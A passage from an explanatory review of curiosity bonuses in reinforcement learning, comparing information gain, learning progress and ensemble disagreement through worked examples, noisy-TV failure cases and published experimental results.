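### Estimating the gain before acting

VIME computes the gain only after the agent has observed the result of its action. An agent that plans ahead needs the expected gain, which it can compute as the difference between the two entropies without updating its beliefs. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* approximates this difference with an ensemble of networks and uses it in planning. The agent simulates sequences of actions, predicts the outcomes and the information each would yield, and trains its policy on the simulated experience.

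The paper tests this on two noisy versions of the Mountain Car task, in which a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to leave a valley. The noise is the same everywhere in one version, while in the other it is stronger at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. Each agent had 1,000 steps to reach the goal, and the researchers repeated each experiment 20 times.

| Bonus, with planning | Solved with uniform noise | Solved with varying noise |
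|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Entropy of the forecast | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Uniform noise shouldn't attract the agent to any particular place, but entropy did much worse in that version too. So much of information gain's advantage in this task must come from something other than resistance to noise. The researchers suggest that errors in the networks' estimates distort the entropy even when the noise is uniform.

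Planning mattered as well. With uniform noise, an agent that received the information bonus only after acting earned the same minimum score as a random agent. In a set of mazes with a single reward at the goal, planning without the bonus brought no significant improvement, but an agent that planned with the bonus usually reached the goal in far fewer steps.

A more recent method penalises noise instead of merely ignoring it. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) uses the reward

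$$r_{\text{int}} = V_{\text{epi}} - \lambda\log\left(1 + \frac{\big[V_{\text{ale}} - \alpha\tilde V_{\text{epi}}\big]_+}{\sigma_0^2}\right)$$

Here $V_{\text{epi}}$ estimates what the agent can still learn at a state, $V_{\text{ale}}$ estimates the noise there, and $\tilde V_{\text{epi}}$ estimates what it could learn in the next few steps. The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero. An agent in front of the static screen would lose reward, but it could cross a noisy corridor without penalty if the corridor led to something it could learn. The method depends on distinguishing noise from ignorance even more than pure information gain does, because a wrong estimate could drive the agent away from a place it doesn't understand.

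### What the guarantees require

Noise cancels exactly only if the agent updates its beliefs exactly. VIME uses a separate bell curve for each weight, so it can't represent the belief that two weights add up to 1 when neither is known. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) replaced these curves with a posterior that lets weights vary together, and the agent explored considerably more efficiently on all three tasks tested. The learning algorithm was otherwise the same, so the researchers attribute the improvement to the better posterior.

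A better posterior doesn't always improve performance much. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration* compared ensembles with Gaussian processes, which provide a full posterior over functions, on a chain of 50 states with a large reward at the far end. The Gaussian processes performed only marginally better.

The agent's prior must also include the truth, or at least hypotheses arbitrarily close to it. Under this and some technical conditions, *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that the information bonus tends to zero as data accumulate, for environments made up of a fixed function plus bell-shaped noise. The agent's estimate of future reward then converges to what it would be without the bonus. For one class of functions, the paper gives a rate of

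$$n^{-1/(2 + d/\alpha)}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $d$ the number of inputs and $\alpha$ a measure of how smooth the function is. With $\alpha = 2$, halving this quantity takes 8 times as much data if there are 2 inputs, and 4,096 times as much if there are 20. The bonus may therefore fade too slowly to help in a large environment.

If the prior excludes the truth, the agent can keep earning the bonus. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities, a 40% or a 60% chance of heads. Each head shifts its beliefs towards 60%, and each tail shifts them back by the same factor, so the agent never settles on either hypothesis. Whenever it has seen equal numbers of heads and tails, it considers both hypotheses equally likely and earns 0.029 bits from the next flip. In 10,000 flips this happens about 80 times on average, which adds up to 2.3 bits, although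 the agent started with only 1 bit of uncertainty.

Rewarding the fall in entropy would prevent this. The agent would lose reward whenever it became less certain, so its total could never exceed the 1 bit of uncertainty it started with. But this reward would also penalize the agent for discovering that it had been overconfident.

The remaining obstacle is computation. In Aslanides's software, the computation needed for planning with the Kullback-Leibler agent grows with the square of the number of hypotheses, because the agent has to recalculate the entropy of its beliefs at every imagined step. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) note in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that even a 6 by 6 grid with two kinds of tile has about 70 billion possible layouts. Their agents could handle larger grids only by considering a small selection of layouts or treating each tile separately. Many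 practical methods avoid computing a full posterior and instead use learning progress, as Hou and colleagues do, or the disagreement between several models.

### Facts that can be learned but don't matter

An agent rewarded for information gain would keep reading the catalogue even with perfect Bayesian updating, because each page yields 1 bit. That is nearly four times as much as the first flip of the coin, even though no task depends on the information.

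Aslanides and colleagues show similar behavior in the Kullback-Leibler agent in a maze. It finds the reward dispenser by step 36 but keeps exploring, because it is not rewarded for what the dispenser gives out. By step 440 it has discovered more than 90% of the maze and is still gaining information from tiles it has already visited. After $v$ visits to an empty tile, the agent assigns a probability of $(v+1)/(v+2)$ to the tile being empty, so it never becomes completely certain. The designers intended this behavior for an agent with no task, but the same bonus could delay an agent that has one.

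The simplest remedy is to give curiosity a small weight. Imagine that the test room also has a lever that gives 0.1 points per pull, and that the agent can either pull the lever or read a page. If a bit is worth 1 point, the agent reads all thousand pages first. If a bit is worth 0.05 points, it only pulls the lever. But it would also ignore a page describing a better lever, unless it already knew that the page was relevant.

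Houthooft and colleagues varied the weight of the information-gain bonus in Mountain Car. Too large a weight made the agent explore more but do worse at the task, and too small a weight made it no better than an agent without the bonus. A wide range in between worked well with three learning algorithms. But Mountain Car has only a position and a speed to explore, so the useful range could be narrower in a richer environment.

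A weight that shrinks over time lets the agent explore first and concentrate on the task later. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) does this for an agent that plays a series of $K$ matches. In match $k$, the weight is

$$\beta(k) = \beta^{\max} - \frac{k-1}{K-1}\big(\beta^{\max} - \beta^{\min}\big)$$

so it falls in equal steps from its maximum in the first match to its minimum in the last. This suits a series whose length the designer knows. In an open-ended task, the designer has to guess when the agent will have learned enough, and an agent that meets something important late will have little curiosity left. A schedule also doesn't change which facts the agent learns first, so the agent may use up its curious period on the catalogue.

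Aslanides and colleagues describe BayesExp, an algorithm by Tor Lattimore that replaces the schedule for the weight with a threshold. The agent normally pursues the task but switches to seeking information for a while whenever the expected information gain exceeds the threshold. The threshold falls towards zero over time, which guarantees that the agent's average shortfall in reward disappears in the long run. However, the expected gain from a thousand unread pages would exceed most thresholds, and as the threshold falls, even a few remaining pages would make the agent start reading again.

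Designers can also restrict what the agent has beliefs about. The bonus in *Hierarchical Belief Modeling* counts only information about the game's hidden parameters and its relics, so the agent would earn nothing for learning other facts. In the maze experiments, when the Kullback-Leibler agent was unsure only about the dispenser's location, it stopped exploring deliberately as soon as it found the dispenser. When it had separate beliefs about every tile, it went on to visit nearly all of them. The restriction works only if the designer knows in advance which facts matter, because the agent cannot discover that a fact is important if it has no hypotheses about it.

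A more general solution is to value information by how much it improves the agent's decisions. If $R$ is the total task reward, the value of an observation $o$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R\mid o,\pi]\Big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R\mid\pi]$$

The value of information from an observation $o$ is the agent's expected reward if it observes $o$ before choosing a policy, minus its expected reward if it chooses without observing $o$. Suppose the agent must choose between two levers, one of which gives 10 points and the other nothing, and only page 613 of 1,000 reveals which is which. The agent can expect 5 points without reading that page and 10 after reading it, so the page is worth 5 points and every other page is worth nothing. An agent that seeks only information considers all the pages equal and would read about 500 of them, on average, before reaching the right one.

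The calculation becomes much harder when facts are useful only in combination. If the agent needs two pages together to identify the right lever, each page has zero value by itself. The agent then has to consider whole sequences of observations and how it would act after each. In principle, a Bayesian agent that maximises expected task reward already does this and needs no curiosity bonus. Aslanides and colleagues call this agent AIξ.

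In practice, AIξ often explored too little. In a maze of 20 by 20 tiles, it stayed at a mediocre dispenser and never found the better one. In the smaller maze, it earned less reward than the Square and Shannon agents, which stayed on the dispenser only because its payouts were random. Aslanides could not explain this. He thought a programming error unlikely, and the result did not change when AIξ's planner simulated more than three times as many futures per decision.

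AIξ can also fail because of its prior. In another of Aslanides's experiments, the agent began by strongly believing that the neighbouring tiles were traps where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It lost only 1 point per step by waiting in the corner, so it stayed there for the entire run and never discovered that there were no traps. A large enough bonus for information would have made the agent step onto one of those tiles to find out, whether or not the traps were real.

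## Learning progress as reward

An agent that seeks information gain has to keep explicit beliefs about the world, and it can go wrong when those beliefs exclude the truth. An agent that seeks learning progress only has to keep track of its mistakes. It compares the error its model used to make with the error it makes now, and the fall is its bonus:

$$r_t^i = e_{\text{old}} - e_{\text{new}}$$

An agent rewarded for learning progress earns a bonus only while its model is improving. The difference between its earlier and later prediction errors is close to zero in front of a noisy television, where both errors are large, and in front of a blank wall, where both are small.

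### Progress on a coin

Suppose the agent predicts each flip of the test world's fair coin with the average of the $n$ flips it has seen, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The next flip has a variance of 0.25, and the average of $n$ earlier flips has a variance of $0.25/n$. The two are independent, so the expected squared error is

$$0.25\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

and one more flip lowers it by

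$$0.25\left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{n+1}\right)=\frac{0.25}{n(n+1)}$$

This is 0.0023 after 10 flips and 0.000025 after 100. The progress from the second flip onwards adds up to 0.25, which is what a bonus for prediction error gives the agent at almost every look.

The calculation judges the old and new models on a fresh flip that neither has seen. An agent could also judge them on the flip it has just learned from, which is cheaper because it needs no further observation. But training on a flip moves the average towards that flip, so the error on it always falls, even when the average has moved away from the truth. The expected fall is

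$$0.25\,\frac{2n+1}{n(n+1)}$$

or $2n+1$ times the real progress. It shrinks roughly as $0.5/n$, so slowly that the total grows without limit.

The problem is worse if the model moves a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards every new observation, as a network with a constant learning rate roughly does. Each update then reduces the squared error on that observation by the same proportion, $1-(1-\alpha)^2$. The supposed progress is a fixed share of the prediction error, so the agent is again drawn to the noisy television.

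The table applies both measures to the test world, for an agent that predicts with averages and starts from 0.5.

| Object | Progress judged on a fresh observation | Progress judged on the observation just learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0.25 at the second look, then 0 | 0.25 at the first look, then 0 |
| Coin | $0.25/(n(n+1))$ after $n$ looks | About $0.5/n$ after $n$ looks |
| Static screen | $50/(n(n+1))$ after $n$ looks | About $100/n$ after $n$ looks |
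| Catalogue | 0 for an unread page, 0.25 for a page read a second time | 0.25 for each unread page |
| Trapdoor | Depends on how fast the model learns the room | Depends on how fast the model learns the room |

With fresh observations, the static screen becomes less rewarding than a catalogue page after about 14 looks. With reused ones, it takes about 400.

No page of the catalogue helps to predict another, so an agent that measures its progress on new pages makes none by reading on, however much it has memorised. Whether a progress-seeking agent works through a thousand useless facts therefore depends on whether it measures progress on new pages or on pages it has already read, where memorising counts. Neither measure accounts for whether the agent can come back after going through the trapdoor.

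### From Schmidhuber to neural networks

Schmidhuber's second paper of 1991 proposed rewarding improvement. *Curiosity-Critic* writes a one-step version of his idea as

$$r_t^i = e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{t+1})$$

where $\theta_t$ is the model before a training step on the current transition, $\theta_{t+1}$ is the model after it, and $e_t(\theta)$ is the error that a model $\theta$ makes on that transition. Both errors refer to the observation the model has just learned from, so this version has the flaw described above.

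In the 2000s, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan applied the idea to robotics. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) describes the measure from Oudeyer and Kaplan's 2007 work with Verena Hafner as the change in prediction errors over time. *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (Lopes, Lang and colleagues, 2012) notes that many such methods estimate progress separately for different regions of the state space. Without that separation, an agent could turn from the static screen to a lamp it already knows and count the drop in error from 50 to 0 as learning.

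Lopes and colleagues themselves measured progress for each pair of state and action. Their agent stores every outcome it has seen after taking an action in a state. It then predicts each stored outcome with a model trained on all the others, a procedure known as leave-one-out cross-validation, and averages the losses. It repeats the calculation without the last $k$ outcomes and takes the difference:

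$$\hat\zeta(s,a) = \text{CV}(D^{-k}) - \text{CV}(D)$$

Here $D$ is the full set of outcomes and $D^{-k}$ is the set without the last $k$ (10 in the experiments). No model predicts an outcome it has trained on, so reusing training data can't create false progress. For worlds whose rules don't change, Lopes and colleagues prove that expected progress falls as $1/n^2$, the same rate as for the coin.

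They built this measure into R-MAX, an algorithm that plans as if every action it hasn't tried often enough led to the highest possible reward. In R-MAX, an action counts as known after a fixed number of visits. With cautious settings, the theory requires more than a million visits per action in a world of 10 states and 5 actions. In the modified algorithm, an action instead counts as known once progress falls below a threshold.

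The tests used a world of 25 states, some much noisier than others, with 20 runs per setting. The progress version needed only moderately more steps to find the best policy than R-MAX did when R-MAX had the right number of visits for each state. With the wrong numbers, R-MAX failed to find the best policy, while the progress version succeeded. The progress version also recovered when the researchers changed the rules of one state after 900 steps. R-MAX did not, because it relied only on visit counts and did not check whether its predictions were still right.

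A replication under the same title weakens this evidence. Chartouny, Nadal and Khamassi (2024) reproduced the results only partially, because the original left out details of the protocol.

The full measure adds to $\hat\zeta$ a safety margin proportional to the spread of the individual losses. In the published formula, this margin also causes a problem because the spread does not shrink with more data. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the spread stays at about 0.66 nats, so an agent with a low threshold would never consider that coin known.

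Retraining a large neural network for every stored outcome is infeasible. Achiam and Sastry, among others, instead compared the current network with a copy saved a few updates earlier. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, point out that if the copy is too recent, the agent may give up on something hard before it has had time to improve. They add that using an older copy requires the agent to store all the copies in between, and they consider storing more than three impractical.

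Their solution keeps a single old model, whose weights are a running average of past weights:

$$\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

The agent's reward is the old model's loss minus the new model's loss on observations it has just collected and not yet trained on. The old model is an average of past versions of the model, and with $\gamma = 0.9995$ it covers about the last 2,000 updates. For a coin flip, an average of past estimates is steadier than the latest estimate, so the agent would get a slightly negative reward for watching pure noise.

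Kim and colleagues put a robot in the middle of a simulated room, where it could only turn its head. Each quarter of the room contained spheres. Some stayed still, some went back and forth, some moved at random, and others chased each other, played peekaboo or imitated another sphere. The robot received the positions of visible spheres directly, so it didn't have to learn to see.

In a room that mixed the different types, the progress agent learned faster than all the comparison agents for seven of eight lifelike behaviours and ended with the most accurate model for six. The comparison agents included random network distillation and an ensemble. The error bars come from the best five of ten runs, so they probably understate how much the results vary.

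### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues replaced the old model with a network that remembers how large its errors were. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 and works as follows:

1. A forward model predicts the next observation. The agent records the logarithm of its mean squared error, $\varepsilon_t^{(\tau)}$, where $\tau$ counts the model's updates.
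2. A second network $g$, the error model, learns from recent records to predict the log error that the previous version of the forward model would have made after the same observation and action.
3. The bonus is the predicted old error minus the actual new one:

$$r_t^i = g^{(\tau)}(o_t,a_t) - \varepsilon_t^{(\tau)}$$

When the agent watches the screen of static, the error model soon learns to predict the forward model's usual error. The forward model keeps making that error, so the bonus averages zero. The agent computes the error before training on the new observation, so memorising that observation doesn't count as progress.

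The logarithm makes the bonus depend on proportional improvement, so a fall in error from 0.0002 to 0.0001 gives the same bonus as a fall from 0.2 to 0.1. An agent could therefore keep collecting a bonus from the lamp while its network refines a prediction that is already good enough for any purpose.

### What the theorem proves

Hou and colleagues prove a weaker link between the bonus and information gain than their term "monotone indicator" implies. The term would mean an observation with a larger information gain always earns a larger bonus.

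It starts from Gaussian noise and further assumes that the log probability of the data $D$ under a model $\theta$ is $-c\log \text{MSE}(\theta)$ plus a constant, with $c > 0$. The bonus in the theorem is

$$r^i = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[\log\text{MSE}(\theta)\big] - \log\text{MSE}(\theta_D)$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the agent's prior over models and $\theta_D$ is the model that fits the data best. The conclusion is

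$$r^i \ge \frac{1}{c}\,\text{IG}$$

together with the result that the bonus is zero when the information gain is zero and, under a further condition, only then.

A lower bound doesn't guarantee that a larger information gain earns a larger bonus. If an agent considers two hypotheses equally likely and the data are 16 times as probable under the first, the information gain is 0.68 bits and the bonus is $2/c$. If the agent was instead already 99% sure of the first hypothesis, and the same amount of data is $2^{400}$ times as probable under it, the gain is only about 0.014 bits, because the data mostly confirm what the agent already believed, but the bonus is $4/c$. Ratios this large can occur with images because every pixel counts as evidence. Both cases satisfy the theorem, even though the smaller gain earns twice the bonus.

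The bound also doesn't rule out an agent being drawn to a noisy television. It guarantees some reward when the agent learns a lot, but keeping the agent away from noise would require an upper limit on its reward when it learns very little.

The algorithm also differs from the theorem in that the theorem averages over all the models the agent considers possible, whereas the algorithm's error model $g$ averages over the past errors of a single network. Hou and colleagues offer a second theorem to show that the averaging is necessary, because the bonus could otherwise be negative when the agent has learned something. Their proof needs a model that fits the data better than $\theta_D$, but no such model exists if $\theta_D$ is the best fit, as they recommend. They acknowledge that the method is hard to analyse without assuming Gaussian noise, and they rely on experiments for that case.

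### How progress monitoring performed

In the test with copied and random pairs of handwritten digits, the bonus for both kinds reached zero after about 150 training steps. The Aleatoric Mapping Agent's bonuses took about 400 steps to reach zero and meanwhile differed between the two kinds. A third method, EDT, which rewards observations that are far in time from those in memory, gave larger bonuses to the random pairs throughout.

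Hou and colleagues tested agents in a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 states to visit, running each method 10 times without any task reward. With a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room, progress monitoring visited 1,434 states, more than any other method. It also visited the most, 1,340, when standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. In the maze without noise, EDT visited 1,276 states and progress monitoring about 1,269, a figure implied by its reported average over the three settings. The two were practically level there, although Hou and colleagues write that progress monitoring covered the most states in every setting.

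The widest comparison used the Mountain Car task. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and showed random numbers. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells, and the table gives the percentage each agent reached over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 | 12.4% |
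| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 | 33.1% |
| EDT (distance in time from remembered states) | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 | 34.9% |
| EME (distance between successive states) | 89.2 ± 3.4 | 32.5 ± 11.3 | 63.6% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric Mapping Agent | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 | 60.0% |
| Prediction error with inverse dynamics features | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 | 85.9% |

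Progress monitoring came first with noise, but its lead of 6 points over the ensemble is small compared with the spread of its own results, and five runs are too few to tell which is better. Without noise, it came fifth of seven. Its small drop when noise was added is partly due to this lower starting point.

Inverse dynamics features did almost as well as the ensemble until the agent could trigger noise itself, and then they did worst of all. The mapping agent's poor performance is more surprising, because its designers built it for this kind of noise.

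Progress monitoring had the highest score in four of six settings, which were three Atari games, each with and without an action that shows random photographs. Adding this noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and made practically no difference in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the best score in the normal version of Space Invaders but lost its entire score when noise was added. In Montezuma's Revenge, progress monitoring earned a substantial score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed about 50 million. Its bonus had been fading but jumped when the agent entered a new part of the game.

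Hou and colleagues also ran experiments in a small grid maze where stepping into lava is fatal. Progress monitoring did about as well as prediction error with inverse dynamics features, and both reached the goal far more often than the other methods. The maze had no source of noise, so these experiments did not test progress monitoring's main advantage.

### Estimating the error that will remain

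*Curiosity-Critic* starts from a broader aim. The agent should improve its predictions for every transition it has ever visited, not just the latest one. Computing this after each step would mean running the model on its whole history. But if the agent adds up the improvements over all of training without discounting, most terms cancel. What remains for each visit is the error at the time of the visit minus the error the model will make on the same transition at the end of training:

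$$r_t^i = e_t(\theta_t) - e_t(\theta_{\text{end}})$$

The agent can't know its future error, so it trains a small network, the critic, to estimate that error. The critic learns from the model's error just after each update. Predicting how hard something is to learn should be easier than learning it. In the experiment, the critic came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400 of 35,000.

The test used the 30 by 30 grid described earlier, half of which shows only random bits. The agent started near the middle. The table gives the model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs, and the share of late training the agent spent there.

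| Reward | Final error | Time in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Current error minus the true noise level | 1.74 ± 0.06 | 95.3% |
| Current error minus a neural critic's estimate | 1.86 ± 0.08 | 70.9% |
| Current error minus a separate average for each cell | 1.91 ± 0.07 | 32.0% |
| Random network distillation on the agent's position | 2.22 ± 0.11 | 52.8% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 ± 0.38 | 42.6% |
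| One-step learning progress | 2.94 ± 0.40 | 32.2% |
| Visit count | 5.59 ± 0.79 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation on the random bits | 6.84 ± 0.21 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 ± 0.15 | About 0% |

One-step progress, which tests the model on the observation it has just learned from, did far better than prediction error but worse than moving at random. This fits the coin calculation, in which reusing observations produces false progress. One-step progress still did better than a fixed share of the prediction error would have, perhaps because the network shares weights between cells and its optimiser rescales each update.

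The critic's advantage must come from smoothing, because if it exactly matched the average error after each update, its reward would on average equal one-step progress. But the neural critic also transfers what it learns between cells in the same row or column. The model needed 13,400 steps to bring its error below 3 with the neural critic, compared with 25,300 with a separate average for each cell.

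The time an agent spends in learnable cells explains only part of the results. *Curiosity-Critic* attributes the visit-count agent's large error to time spent on noise, yet the random agent spent more time on noise and ended with less than half the error. The order in which an agent visits cells, or how evenly it covers them, presumably matters too.

Random movement was also an unusually strong baseline, because the agent started next to the learnable half and no obstacles blocked its path. The experiment did not include ensembles, and no one has yet shown that the critic works with images or in larger worlds.

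### Noise, forgetting and plateaus

Errors vary from one observation to the next, so any estimate of progress partly reflects chance. Suppose an agent guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions that have no pattern, and compares its accuracy in the first and second halves of its last 15 tries. Chance alone will typically produce a difference of about 26 percentage points in one direction or the other. If the agent counts drops in accuracy as negative progress, these differences average out. A longer window gives a steadier estimate, but the agent then takes longer to notice that it has stopped learning.

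Chartouny and colleagues argue that falls in performance shouldn't count as negative. An agent whose errors increase may have forgotten something, or the task may have changed, and in both cases it should explore more. They cite an experiment in which people's exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within a few trials of a change in the task. They propose rewarding the absolute value of the change in performance. But on the patternless questions, the absolute difference averages about 21 points, so the agent would keep receiving a bonus for guessing.

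Forgetting is a separate problem for neural networks, because training on one thing can worsen predictions about another. An agent might learn to predict the lamp, go to look at other objects, and return to find that its error on the lamp has risen from 0 to 0.1. Learning the lamp again earns it 0.1. If the agent also loses 0.1 for the rise, the cycle earns it nothing. If rises are ignored, it earns 0.1 each time it repeats the cycle, and if the reward is the absolute change in error, it earns 0.2. Ignoring rises is common in practice. For example, the experiments in *Curiosity-Critic* set all negative rewards to zero.

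An agent seeking learning progress can also make the opposite mistake and leave too early. Suppose the bits in the catalogue followed a rule that became visible only after 300 pages. Until then, the agent's predictions for unread pages would not improve, so it would leave long before it reached that point. It can't distinguish a plateau from pure noise by its prediction error alone.

An agent is sometimes right to leave a task on which it is making no progress. Lopes and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can't learn to repair a cupboard until it knows how to handle tools. But once the robot has mastered the tools, it has to try the cupboard again to discover that it can now make progress, and a bonus based on its earlier attempts gives it no reason to do so.

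### Do people follow learning progress?

Hou and colleagues took their inspiration from an experiment in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021). In that paper, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues analysed data from 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player saw a monster from one family and guessed which of two foods it liked. In three families, the monster's appearance determined the answer, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the answer was random. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 turns in which they could choose the family themselves.

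The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families and that they would be tested. On average, this group spent 37% of its turns on the random family, which could not be learned, more than on any other. The 186 players without a goal spent 23% of their turns there and preferred the easiest family.

Ten and colleagues then modelled each player's choices using the recent share of correct guesses and the recent change in that share. A model with both measures fitted better than a model with either one alone for 71% of players with a goal and 74% of those without.

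Ten and colleagues also compared players whose choices mainly followed progress with players who mainly sought out families where they made many mistakes. Of the progress followers, 64% mastered all three learnable families, against 35% of the others. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from the players' own choices, so the difference doesn't show that following progress caused the better results. Someone who happens to be learning a family quickly, and stays with it, will look like a progress follower.

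People in general were not strongly attracted to progress either. On a normalised scale, the average weight on progress was 0.08 in the group without a goal and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both. These averages are hard to distinguish from zero, and the wide spread means that many players tended to avoid the families in which they were improving. The combined model's better fit shows that changes in performance influenced people's choices, but in different directions for different people.

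Two further experiments found a more consistent attraction to learning progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues), people moved freely between environments with noisy but learnable sequences and were more likely to stay where they were making more progress. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result with 102 children who guessed where characters were hiding. In both experiments, novelty also influenced what participants chose next. Since every sequence contained something to learn, neither experiment tested whether an interest in progress would keep people away from pure noise.

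## Disagreement between models as reward

An agent that follows its learning progress finds out what a visit to a state was worth only after making it. An agent with several forward models can estimate this in advance by comparing their predictions. The models should agree where the agent has plenty of data, but their predictions differ where it has little because each model generalizes differently.

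Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, turned this difference into a curiosity bonus. They borrowed the idea from query by committee, a way of training a classifier with few labelled examples, in which the learner asks for labels on the examples that divide a group of models most. Their agent trains five forward models. Each starts with different random weights and learns from its own random sample of the agent's experience. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

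$$r_t^i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|f_k(o_t,a_t) - \bar f(o_t,a_t)\right\|^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of models, $f_k$ is the prediction of model $k$, and $\bar f$ is the average prediction. The formula doesn't contain the next observation, so the agent can calculate the bonus for an action before taking it.

### Why the models agree about noise

After many flips of the test world's coin, every model predicts the average outcome, about 0.5. The predictions are still wrong at every flip, but they agree, so the bonus disappears. Early on, the models disagree because each model's average depends on which flips are in its sample. The variance between models is about $0.25/n$ after $n$ flips, or 0.025 after 10 and 0.0025 after 100.

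The bonus at the first look depends on what untrained models predict. If their guesses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as assumed in the table, the variance is 1/12 for each bit.

| Object | Bonus at the first look | Bonus afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0.08 | 0 once every model has trained on it |
| Coin | 0.08 | About $0.25/n$ after $n$ looks |
| Static screen | 17 | About $50/n$ after $n$ looks |
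| Catalogue | 0.08 | 0.08 for each unread page, 0 for a page every model has trained on |
| Trapdoor | High if the models' guesses about the room differ | Depends on what the room contains |

The screen's bonus falls slowly, staying above that of an unread page for about 600 looks. Like the formulas for the other bonuses, this one has no term for whether the agent can come back through the trapdoor.

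When each model is trained on its own sample of the data, drawn with replacement, each sample leaves out about 37% of the observations. After the agent has read a page once, roughly two of the five models have therefore not been trained on it. Their predictions about the page are still guesses, so its bonus stays about the same. The agent may have to read each page several times before the models' predictions agree.

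### When disagreement measures information gain

Expected information gain is the entropy of the agent's forecast minus the entropy that would remain if it knew which hypothesis was true. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, treat each model in the ensemble as one hypothesis. If every model predicts a bell curve with the same fixed variance $\sigma^2$, the remaining entropy is the same everywhere, so the agent only has to maximise the entropy of its forecast. That entropy rises as the models' predictions move apart, but it has no simple formula, so Sekar and colleagues use the variance across the models' predictions instead.

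When this variance $V$ is small compared with $\sigma^2$, the combined forecast is close to a single bell curve with variance $\sigma^2 + V$, and the information gain is about

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{V}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

nats. For the coin after 100 flips, this gives 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits, which matches the exact Bayesian calculation.

Disagreement matches information gain only if the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is the same everywhere. Suppose one dial has a noise variance of 0.01 and another has a variance of 1. After 100 readings of each, the next reading of either dial yields 0.005 nats of information, but the models disagree 100 times as much about the noisy one. An agent that always chose the larger disagreement would read the noisy dial about 100 times for every reading of the quiet one. Sekar and colleagues note that with uneven noise, their bonus still measures what the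 agent can learn about the average outcome. But it doesn't account for how little each noisy reading contributes to learning that average.

Disagreement can also be zero when there is a lot to learn. Suppose half the models predict that a screen will turn entirely black or entirely white at random, and the other half predict that each of its 200 pixels will turn black or white independently. All the models predict the same grey picture on average, so the variance between their average predictions is zero. But one look at the screen would show which half is right, a gain of 1 bit.

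Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, avoid both problems in principle. In their method, MAX, each model predicts a full probability distribution $p_k$ over the next state, and the bonus is

$$u(s,a) = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k)$$

This is the information-gain formula itself, with the ensemble standing in for the agent's beliefs. It gives the full 1 bit for the screen.

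For continuous quantities, such as the joint angles of a robot, MAX loses much of this advantage. Each model predicts a single bell curve, which can't represent two separate outcomes. Shyam and colleagues also replace each predicted variance with a weighted average of a fixed upper limit (90%) and the model's own prediction (10%). They worried that the agent would otherwise waste effort matching tiny variances in a deterministic world. But the averaging makes the noise look nearly equal everywhere, which is close to the assumption behind the simpler bonus.

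### The experiments of 2019

Pathak and colleagues first checked that their bonus did not hurt performance where there was little noise. In ordinary Atari games, it did as well as earlier bonuses or slightly better in most cases. They also tried rewarding the variance of the models' errors instead of the variance of their predictions, which did much worse. If the true value is 0.5 and two models predict 0 and 1, the models disagree strongly, but their errors are equally large, so the error-based bonus is zero.

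Three experiments then introduced noise. In the original version of the handwritten-digit test, the disagreement bonus fell almost to zero for both the predictable and the random pairs, while the prediction error stayed higher for the random ones. In a copy of the maze with the television and remote control, disagreement did better than prediction error when the television was present and about as well when it was absent. Disagreement also did better than prediction error in Atari games with sticky actions, where the game was as likely to repeat the previous action as to carry out the new one.

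The largest difference came in an experiment with a real robot arm and three objects on a table. For each action, the robot chose a point on the table, an angle, and whether to push or grasp, which gave it about 1.6 million options. It received no task reward. After 700 interactions, the researchers tested each method with 80 actions on objects the robot had never seen.

| Method | Actions that touched an object |
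|---|---|
| Disagreement | 67% |
| Random actions | 17% |
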